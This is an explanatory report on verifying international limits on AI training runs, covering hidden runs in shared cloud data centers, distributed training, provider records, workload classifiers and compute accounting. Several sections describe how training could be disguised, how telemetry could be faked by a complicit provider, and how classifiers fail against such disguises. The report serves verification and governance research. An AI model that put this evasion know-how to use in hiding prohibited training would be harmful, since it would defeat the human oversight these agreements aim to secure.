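# Hiding large AI training runs in shared cloud data centers or across separate sites

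## The claim that large training runs cannot be hidden

When two states agree to limit the size of the AI models that anyone may train, each needs a way to check that the other complies. If the United States and China made such an agreement, American officials could demand records from American companies, but they would depend on satellite images, intelligence work and whatever inspections the agreement allowed to learn what was happening in China. Chinese officials would face the same difficulty in checking the United States. Each state would be a verifier, meaning a state or body that checks whether another party keeps to an agreement or rule.

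Proposals for such limits usually assume, as Rahman (2026) states it in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, that the data centers behind the most advanced models take up too much space and draw too much power to hide. On this view, a regulator can track them with satellite images and by monitoring the power grid. Two arrangements cast doubt on this assumption. A developer might place a run among the ordinary customers of a commercial cloud, where observers can see the building but not the work inside it. Or a developer might spread the run over distant sites that exchange little data, so that no single site stands out.

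### Training, inference and rented chips

Today's AI models consist mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly passes text or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a user's question. The same hardware can do both, so a building full of suitable chips does not by itself show that anyone is training a model there.

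That hardware consists of AI chips, processors specialized for doing many multiplications at once. Analysts usually compare quantities of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman also works.

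A developer does not need to own the chips it uses for training. A cloud company, called the provider, can rent them to a customer, called the tenant, who may be on a different continent from the machines. A multi-tenant data center serves many tenants at once, so its owner, its operator and the developer training a model there may be three different organizations.

### How to measure a training run

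The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. One such operation is a FLOP. A frontier training run, in these terms, is the training of a model with about as much computation as the most capable models of its time. There are two ways of arriving at the total. The first starts from the model:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the computer works out the correction. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Dividing that total by 6 and by the number of parameters gives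 about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The first formula is of little use to an outside verifier, who does not know the model. The second uses only quantities that a verifier may be able to observe or estimate. Setting utilization to its highest plausible value gives an upper limit on the computation a known group of chips could have done in a given period.

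A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days at 40 percent utilization needs about 29,000 H100s, in a facility that draws about 35 megawatts. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run must average about 1.16 × 10^19 operations per second. An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format, or about 4 × 10^14 at 40 percent utilization. The power estimate allows 1.2 kilowatts per chip, which covers the chip and its share of the server and cooling.

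The result depends on its assumptions. For example, an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer that could train in that format at the same utilization would need only half the chips. Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B provides a rough check on the method. Rahman cites Meta's report that it trained the model on 16,384 H100s over 54 days. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is most of the total Meta reported.

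The duration matters even more. Rahman takes over a bound that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022, which rests on the thought that a slow run is a waste when everything around it is improving: a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods and more money, will finish first. The longest sensible duration is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At present each dollar buys 1.37 times as much chip performance from one year to the next, training methods become 3 times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. These rates give a limit of about four and a half months, so 100 days is a reasonable figure for a run in today's conditions. An agreement that worked would change this. Rahman supposes that a strict treaty would slow hardware progress to 6 percent a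 year, software to 50 percent and spending to 3 percent, and arrives at 740 days. Over 740 days, 10^26 FLOP takes about 4,000 H100s and less than 5 megawatts. A verifier under a successful treaty would therefore have to find facilities a good deal smaller than those that developers build while they are racing each other.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

A compute threshold is an amount of computation or hardware above which a rule applies. The main thresholds in force trigger disclosure and testing requirements. Under Articles 51 and 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP must carry out safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reporting, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk,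 and carries penalties of up to $1 million. From October 2023 to January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. None of these rules bans large runs, so a company that hid one would avoid only disclosure and testing requirements.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the hardware limit would keep any single unregistered cluster well away from the prohibited level.

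They deliberately set the ban's threshold low because nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms and data make the same amount of compute yield a more capable model each year. Near-frontier models in 2025 were already slightly above the threshold. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

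The table compares these thresholds with some well-known models and converts each total into hardware, using the assumptions from the example above (100 days, 40 percent utilization, 1.2 kilowatts per chip). The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which Rahman cites; OpenAI has not confirmed them.

| Total FLOP | Rule or model | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
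| 10^22 | Monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) | 3 | 3.5 kW |
| 10^24 | Ban begins (Scher and colleagues) | 290 | 0.35 MW |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 2,900 | 3.5 MW |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (estimate) | 6,100 | 7.4 MW |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | 11,000 | 13 MW |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 (estimate) | 19,000 | 23 MW |
| 10^26 | SB 53; formerly Executive Order 14110 | 29,000 | 35 MW |

GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the list probably understates the size of today's largest runs. The lower rows describe industrial sites, but a run at the treaty's limit would fit in a few rooms, so the claim that nobody can hide a frontier data center does not apply to it. A stricter limit would make size even less useful to the verifier.

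### The political setting in 2026

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. The subject has since moved closer to the official agenda. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it an AI dialogue. Both governments said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither text mentions limits on training.

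The first session had already taken place as part of that month's trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments then set the next one for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might agree on how to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

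Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has said that he and Xi both want reasonable safety rules. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". At the beginning of December, the two presidents were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation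 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

A treaty on training runs is still hypothetical, and the one substantive understanding so far has no public means of verification. Rented hardware, however, is already subject to policy. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and extended them to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese organizations can rent computing power. American officials evidently did not think that controlling where chips are shipped was enough to control who uses them.

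### The argument for detectability

The claim that nobody can hide a large training run is really a chain of five premises and a conclusion.

1. A frontier training run needs a great deal of hardware. This follows from the arithmetic above, as long as the threshold is high and the run does not last for years.
2. The hardware sits in few places. Developers have good reasons to concentrate it. Chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly, and connections inside a modern data center carry 400 gigabits per second or more. One site also lets a single staff maintain everything, and lets chips share memory, which makes the run less vulnerable to breakdowns.
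3. A verifier can find those places. Satellite images and power consumption are the obvious means. Scher and colleagues would add supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are inspections at a site of the verifier's choosing.
4. Once a verifier has found a site, it can establish what the chips are doing. The basic task is to tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves could later take over much of the work.
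5. The verifier can identify the user. Where the developer owns the building this is easy. Where it rents, the verifier depends on what the provider knows about its tenants, which is the purpose of know-your-customer checks.

If all five premises hold, the verifier would find evidence of a prohibited run, so a clean record indicates compliance. That record is only as reliable as the weakest premise. For example, a verifier that has located every large data center in a country but cannot tell what they are running will report no violations whether or not there are any.

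Spreading a run over distant sites challenges the premise that the hardware sits in few places, and therefore the premise that a verifier can find those places. Such a run relies on low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Rahman concludes from a simulation that it could exceed every threshold in the table while each site stayed below the 16-chip limit. His model extrapolates a long way from much smaller experiments, and he is most confident about the lower thresholds and least confident above 10^26 FLOP. He also expects that chip registries, together with whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work, could make such runs detectable again.

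Those two premises still hold for a run in a commercial cloud. The hardware is concentrated, the building appears on satellite images, and the provider may well have declared it. The difficulty is establishing what one tenant among many is doing there and who that tenant is.

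## What a shared data center reveals, and to whom

Each customer of a multi-tenant data center has its own contract, and the company that runs the site keeps customers from seeing each other's work. Customers always share the site, its power and its cooling. What else they share varies, and so does how much the company can learn about each customer.

### Kinds of tenancy

Tenants share the most when they use the same server. Software called a hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and the provider rents these to different tenants. Providers bill for them in increments as short as a second, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators.

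A developer training a large model reserves whole servers in a cluster, a group of machines on a fast shared network, for days or months at a time. The provider still owns and repairs the machines, and knows which ones each customer has reserved.

Other tenants bring their own hardware and lease space, power and cooling from the data center company, an arrangement known as colocation. The company knows how much electricity the tenant draws and whose name is on the lease, but it has no records of how the chips are used because the tenant operates them.

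A tenant can also sublet its computing capacity. In Malaysia, the landlord DayOne leased 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, a unit of the Singaporean firm Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. Megaspeed is one of many firms in South-east Asia that give customers in China remote access to advanced Nvidia chips. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 18 megawatts would power 15,000 H100s, enough for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The reports concern who had access to the chips, not what anyone trained on them. A verifier that asked a landlord in DayOne's position for its tenants' names would get the intermediary's name, and would then have to ask the intermediary who was using the hardware.

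DayOne began ending the contracts in November 2026, after the United States put Megaspeed and its units on a trade blacklist. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its buildings in February, after a US investigation had begun.

### The outsider

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much an observer can learn about a data center without entering it. The group's analysts recognize an AI data center in satellite images by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. They count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they work out the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computing hardware. They divide that figure by the power needed for each chip and its supporting equipment to get an approximate number of chips. They check their estimates against permits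 and company statements, and use thermal drone images to help establish whether a site is operating.

The method works well for power. Epoch AI thinks an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the estimate of one building's cooling capacity almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. Finding out who uses the chips is much harder. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of the same site, lists Google DeepMind as the user with the note "speculative". The user may also be a different company from the owner. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

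A training run in a shared data center would be hard to find in such figures. The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier draws about 35 megawatts for 100 days. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, at 946 megawatts of IT power. On a campus of that size, the run would use about 4 percent of the capacity. A run five times larger, completed in the same time, would need 175 megawatts, or about 18 percent.

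Colossus 2 belongs to a single AI developer and is only an example of size here. It is also growing, and Epoch AI has since put it at 1,246 megawatts. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, where DayOne is the landlord, is a closer match for the cloud case. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates the campus's IT power at 473 megawatts and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. DayOne (2026) reported 15 customers across all its markets, but that total does not show how many are at Nusajaya.

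| Campus | IT power | Share of a 35 MW run | Share of a 175 MW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | 473 MW | 7% | 37% |
| Colossus 2, earlier estimate | 946 MW | 4% | 18% |
| Colossus 2, newer estimate | 1,246 MW | 3% | 14% |

These shares are slightly too high, because the runs' power figures include cooling and the campuses' do not. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. Measured in H100-equivalents instead of power, the smaller run would use 29,000 of the 584,000 at Nusajaya, or 5 percent.

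An estimate of 946 megawatts with an error factor of 1.4 means the true value could be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 megawatts. Either run would fit within that margin of error. Data centers also typically use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, which would leave 190 to 380 megawatts unused on a 946-megawatt campus.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating the FLOP performed at a site from the energy it receives, though they caution that such coarse estimates may reveal only large violations. On a busy shared campus, even a perfect meter measuring the whole site's energy use could miss a hidden training run, because if the tenant left, the provider would rent the same chips to someone else and the total would stay much the same.

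### The provider

To bill its tenants, the provider has to record what hardware each one had and for how long. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers in late 2023 and early 2024, found that providers often also track power consumption and the traffic between servers, which they need for maintenance. Some record how busy each chip is. Even a tenant that gives a false name can hardly falsify the number of chips it rented.

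A provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most computation a tenant could have done. For example, 1,000 H100s running continuously for 100 days at peak 16-bit speed would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the provider can rule out a 10^26 FLOP training run on those chips. With 29,000 H100s over the same period, the maximum is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That tenant could have done the large run, or could have trained many small models or answered questions from millions of users. The provider would need more detailed measurements to tell which.

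A training run can be hard to detect in the campus total and still stand out as an order, because few tenants reserve 29,000 chips on one fast network for more than three months. Heim and colleagues expect any one provider to have only a few customers with enough hardware to train a frontier model, so it can examine each of them closely.

This holds for a company that rents out chips, but to a large data center landlord the same run may look like a modest lease. DayOne's customers had committed to about 2.3 gigawatts by September 2026, an average of roughly 150 megawatts each, and three of them had around 200 megawatts or more. A customer of that size may well be a cloud company with many tenants of its own, in which case only that company would see the order for 29,000 chips.

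Whether an order stands out also depends on the compute limit. An order for the roughly 290 H100s needed to reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP would attract little attention at a large cloud company.

### Confidential computing

Heim and colleagues report that providers read their tenants' code or data only when they have permission, when the health of the cluster requires it, or when the law compels them. Confidential computing protects tenants by technical means instead of relying on the provider's restraint. The tenant's work runs inside a protected area of the processor, the trusted execution environment. Outside that area the code and data are encrypted, and the provider does not have the key. The hardware can produce a signed record of the software it is running, which lets the tenant check the protection before sending anything confidential. Nvidia has built confidential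 computing into its chips since the H100.

This means the provider can no longer inspect a job, even when a regulator orders it to. Heim and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, since governments could no longer force providers to hand over their customers' secrets. The provider still knows how many machines the tenant ordered, how long they ran and how much electricity they used, because it has to assign and power them whatever they are computing. It can therefore still estimate the most computing the tenant could have done.

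The same hardware might help a verifier, because a tenant could use signed statements to prove one fact about its work, such as which data it used, without disclosing the rest. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers existing versions probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on them against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break them, because their designers did not have such opponents in mind. A chip's signed statement is therefore weaker evidence when the state under suspicion controls the data center.

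### The inspector on site

An inspector can count the hardware. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors read an identifying number on each chip, compare the numbers with a declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. The cabling would show which servers can work on the same job, and the provider's files, if the agreement gives inspectors access, would show who rented those servers.

An inspector walking through a data center cannot see what the chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Inspectors could also come too late. If a run ended a week before the visit, they would find the same racks running someone else's work. Continuous monitoring would solve this timing problem, and visits at short notice would reduce it.

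Arms control is only a partial model for inspecting data centers. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors counted objects such as the warheads on a missile. Unlike with a missile, a tenant can switch a cluster from a permitted use to a forbidden one between visits by starting a different program.

There are good reasons to limit what inspectors see, especially at a shared site, where the machines of uninvolved tenants stand next to those under inspection. An AI developer's parameters and training code are trade secrets that a competitor could copy. A hospital that rents servers has to protect its patients' records. A ministry or an army may use the same commercial cloud, and Harack notes that states fear revealing weaknesses in their industrial or military systems to others. China and the United States could each reasonably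 worry that the other would use inspections for spying. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and to orders in 2022 under which Microsoft had to give the US government access to at least 42,000 accounts.

Wasil and colleagues suggest a compromise that gives inspectors enough access to establish that no forbidden run is taking place, but not enough to see what the tenants are doing instead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier could presume that a party which refuses to cooperate is in violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is harder to defend if the area a host has closed might hold a defense ministry's files. An agreement would need to settle in advance which areas a host may close and what evidence it must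 offer in place of access.

### Deceived and complicit providers

The provider's records are useful to a verifier only if the provider shares them honestly. They may therefore help expose a tenant that hides a run from its provider, but not a state that hides one with the provider's help.

Suppose a startup rents 29,000 H100s for 100 days and tells the provider that it will use them to run a chatbot. In fact it is training a model with 10^26 FLOP and has not filed the report that the law requires. The provider knows the size and length of the order and can calculate that the startup had enough hardware to cross the reporting threshold. It can ask for evidence of the chatbot's users, or check whether the chips behave as they would when running a chatbot. Confidential computing would hide the startup's code but not its order. If the provider has a duty to report such cases and fears the penalty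 for failing to, the regulator can learn about the suspected run from the provider.

Suppose a government has signed a treaty banning runs of this size, but secretly has a domestic cloud company host one. The company records the order as ordinary commercial work and shows those records to foreign inspectors. Satellite images show the same declared campus as before. Stricter customer checks would not help, because the company already knows who its customer is and what the customer is doing. Confidential computing also makes little difference, because the government doesn't need to hide the run from a company that is helping it.

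Some providers fall between these cases. Many leading AI developers own their data centers or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use, so that developers can't avoid them on the grounds that they aren't customers. A reseller may prefer not to ask what its customers are doing. Where several companies stand between the building and the user, one of them may be complicit while the landlord is deceived. The landlord could still help the verifier, though it would have less information to share.

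If the provider is complicit, the verifier needs evidence the provider cannot alter. Baker and colleagues looked for methods that would work even when a state is determined to conceal a violation. They treat satellite images as a supplement and place more weight on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. They expect a state could get around all of these until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work could begin sooner because they need no new technology. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are.

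## Telling training from other work in a known data center

A provider's records can show that a tenant had enough hardware for a frontier training run, but determining whether the tenant carried one out requires measuring what the chips did. Workload classification uses these measurements to infer whether hardware is training a model, running one or doing something else.

### How training differs from other work

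Training repeats a short cycle of prediction and correction many thousands of times. Each cycle ends with the optimizer update, when the chips adjust the model's parameters. Inference involves only prediction, so it takes about a third as much computation as training on the same amount of text.

This cycle leaves several traces. The chips stay busy for weeks, because idle hardware wastes money. In most large runs, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and work on different data. They combine their corrections in every cycle, which sends a regular burst of traffic across the network. Power draw rises and falls with the cycle, because the optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and uses the chip's arithmetic units less. The developer also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from which the run can resume after a breakdown. For a model the size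 of Llama 3.1-405B, the parameters alone take up about 810 gigabytes.

Inference is less regular than training because its load depends on how many people are using the model. A chip first processes the user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer token by token, spending much of that time waiting for data from memory. Separate groups of chips can serve separate users without exchanging data. Scientific computing can look more like training. A physics simulation may occupy many chips for weeks, exchange data between them at every time step, and save checkpoints.

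A single measurement does not reliably distinguish training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran models on an H100 in 286 ways that did not involve training and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte moved. In 101 cases, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A classifier needs to track how several measurements change over time.

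It also needs measurements from close to the chips. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center in which training and inference share the same chips, using records from an MIT research cluster and Microsoft's cloud. In the model, mixing the two evens out the total power draw, although short, steep changes remain. A meter on the supply line of a shared campus would therefore miss much of the pattern that a sensor on one server could detect.

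### Experiments with willing subjects

In 2022, MIT researchers released monitoring records from their Supercloud cluster as a public challenge to identify computing jobs. Work of this kind showed that a classifier can distinguish machine learning from other computing when nobody is hiding anything. Heim and colleagues reported that some classifiers needed only power data, but warned that the results might not carry over to frontier AI work in a commercial data center.

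Rahman and Tajdari tested the idea on recent hardware. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. None of these reveals the tenant's model, data or code. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, labeled 30-second stretches as training or not with 98.2 percent accuracy. It identified 98.9 percent of the training stretches and mislabeled 3.1 percent of the others as training. On workloads that were not disguised, it was at least 99 percent accurate even for types of chip absent from its training data.

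An outside sensor can do nearly as well under laboratory conditions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, which appeared as a brief lull with a distinctive low-frequency pattern.

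That experiment covered one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters. Its inference examples included prompt processing but not answer generation, so they do not represent an ordinary chatbot's workload.

Who takes the readings matters as much as how accurate they are. If a tenant is deceiving an honest provider, the provider can read the chips' built-in counters itself. But a complicit provider controls the software that reads the counters, and could report invented values or replay values from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari accept that in that case their method would need hardware that protects the readings, signs them on their way to the verifier, and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software. An external probe doesn't rely on the counters, but the verifier needs access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

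In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals that would remain if neither the chip nor the computer around it could be trusted. The method measures how long computations and memory accesses take, since these times shift when other work competes for the chip. This gives evidence of how heavily the hardware is being used. A verifier needs to know more than that, but the evidence is harder to falsify than a reported counter.

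### Experiments with disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari found no earlier systematic attempt to test such classifiers against deliberate deception, so they devised 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. The most relevant results are for disguises left out of its training, because a real evader would try something new. The classifier caught an average of 95 percent of these when the evader did not know its inner workings. When the evader did, the detection rate for the hardest disguise was 43 percent.

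The classifier detected training spread over several chips more easily, recognizing at least 99.6 percent of it in every disguise, because the traffic between chips gave it more evidence. In a separate test on a desktop computer, some disguises made the rest of the machine work much harder. The computer then drew 180 to 230 watts more than the AI chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for undisguised AI and scientific work. A meter at the wall socket detected this extra power, which the chip's own counters missed.

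Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on each of their 17 models. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, but only between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that searches for the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 percent, but they wrote the rule after seeing this disguise, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the rule would catch a new one. The rule also produced some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

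In both experiments, the most successful disguise mixed training with a large amount of inference and changed only a small part of the model. A developer can adapt an existing model this way, but would find it much harder to build a frontier model from scratch. Detection was therefore weakest for a less important kind of violation, at least under a rule about large training runs.

Disguising a training run also slows it down, by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements, so a 100-day run would take 139 to 326 days. Rahman and Tajdari consider such slowdowns prohibitive at frontier scale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state evading an agreement might accept even a doubling of the time or hardware. Their view seems more plausible under a treaty that works. Rahman estimates that under strict limits a run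 could sensibly last 740 days, which is long enough for a 100-day run slowed by any of the four disguises.

Neither experiment gives much direct evidence about a cluster of 29,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and wrote their disguises with standard AI software instead of the lower-level code that a well-funded evader could write. They expect large runs to be more conspicuous because they require so much communication, which is reasonable but untested.

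### A rule based on capacity

A provider can avoid much of this contest by classifying jobs more coarsely. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a rule that sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If a tenant declares that a job is training, the provider classifies it as training. Otherwise the provider compares three quantities with fixed thresholds: the total operations the hardware could have performed, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potentially training.

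They suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations for a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, to account for developers who split a run into several jobs. They would set the speed threshold so low that a run staying below it would take three or four years to reach the legal limit. Three years gives a threshold of about 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. The bandwidth threshold would correspond to the fast connections used in AI clusters. The table applies these thresholds to invented jobs.

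| Job | Total operations | Operations per second | Fast network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training, 29,000 H100s, 100 days | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^19 | Yes | Training |
| Chatbot, 29,000 H100s, 100 days | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^19 | Yes | Training |
| Physics simulation, 2,000 H100s, 1 day | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^18 | Yes | Potentially training |
| Any job, 290 H100s, 100 days | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^17 | Yes | Potentially training |
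| Any job, one server with 8 H100s, 1 week | 4.8 × 10^21 | 7.9 × 10^15 | No | Non-training |

The rule gives the chatbot the same label as the secret training run. In effect, it identifies jobs that could be large training runs, and inspectors then have to find out which ones are.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguise cannot defeat the rule because a tenant can only add fake work to a run, which still needs the same operations, speed and bandwidth. This is right for total operations, which the provider calculates from the hardware it rented out. A tenant can reduce the speed by training more slowly, but the threshold is so low that a run slow enough to stay under it would take three years, which is too long even by Rahman's estimate for a world under a strict treaty.

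The claim is weakest on bandwidth. Seferis and Fist themselves cite small experiments in which low-communication training cut traffic 500-fold. Their rule still works because a frontier-size job would cross the other two thresholds and count as potentially training. The claim also does not extend to the physical traces that classifiers rely on, since several of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises worked by reducing chip or memory use rather than adding activity.

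The lower the legal limit, the more jobs the rule flags unnecessarily. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the same three-year reasoning would put the speed threshold at about 10^16 operations per second. Eleven H100s can reach that speed, so almost any job using more than one server would need a closer look.

### False alarms

Suppose that a country's providers run 10,000 lawful jobs and one prohibited training run in a year. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful jobs would raise about 100 false alarms. Even if it had a 95 percent chance of catching the prohibited run, any given alarm would have less than a 1 percent chance of being real. At the 3.1 percent error rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there would be about 310 false alarms.

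Their figure applies to 30-second stretches, not whole jobs, and a day contains 2,880 such stretches. Averaging over many of them would remove random errors, but it would not help a tenant whose lawful work always resembles training and who would therefore be suspected repeatedly.

Job size is the best filter. If only 50 of the 10,000 jobs use enough hardware for a frontier training run, the verifier can ignore the rest, and a 1 percent error rate gives one false alarm every two years. Seferis and Fist use the same reasoning to argue that unnecessary inspections are affordable, since they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host such runs. A low size threshold removes this advantage because thousands of ordinary jobs would exceed it.

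The parties may also disagree about how sensitive the alarm should be. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator would prefer to catch every run and tolerate false alarms, while a provider would rather not accuse its customers. One compromise would be to let an alarm trigger only a request for more evidence, and to reserve access to a tenant's code for cases that remain unexplained.

### Accounting for all the work

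If an agreement gives the verifier enough access, the verifier can have the operator show what all the chips were doing, rather than trying to detect training itself. Scher and Thiergart describe this approach, called compute accounting, as do Baker and colleagues. It would work roughly as follows.

1. Inspectors count the chips and work out how much computation they could have done in a given period.
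2. The operator keeps a register of jobs, with the code, data and checkpoints needed to repeat them.
3. The verifier selects segments of these jobs at random and runs them again in a data center that both sides trust. For training, it starts from one checkpoint and sees whether it arrives at approximately the next. For inference, it repeats a sample of the prompts.
4. The verifier adds up the work it has confirmed and subtracts it from the total. The remainder must be too small for a prohibited run.

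A verifier must account for more of a data center's work when the compute limit on training runs is lower. At 40 percent utilization, 29,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The verifier must account for more than 90 percent of that work to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 99 percent to rule out one of 10^24 FLOP.

Honest records may not be that exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An operator who falsely claimed that the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP went to repeated calculations could use them for something else. That is five times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

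An operator might also fabricate the records. Baker and colleagues therefore want to verify that the declared job produces the declared result and that nobody could have written a matching record without doing the work. They would require the developer to start from verifiably random parameters and use the training data in a random order, which makes it hard to construct a false history backwards from a desired result. Another check uses models' tendency to memorize their most recent training data best. Researchers have done only limited testing of these methods, and new kinds of forgery remain possible.

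Some of the obstacles are practical. The same program can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier has to distinguish this variation from signs of cheating. The two governments would also need a data center that each trusts not to leak its models, and building one would take time.

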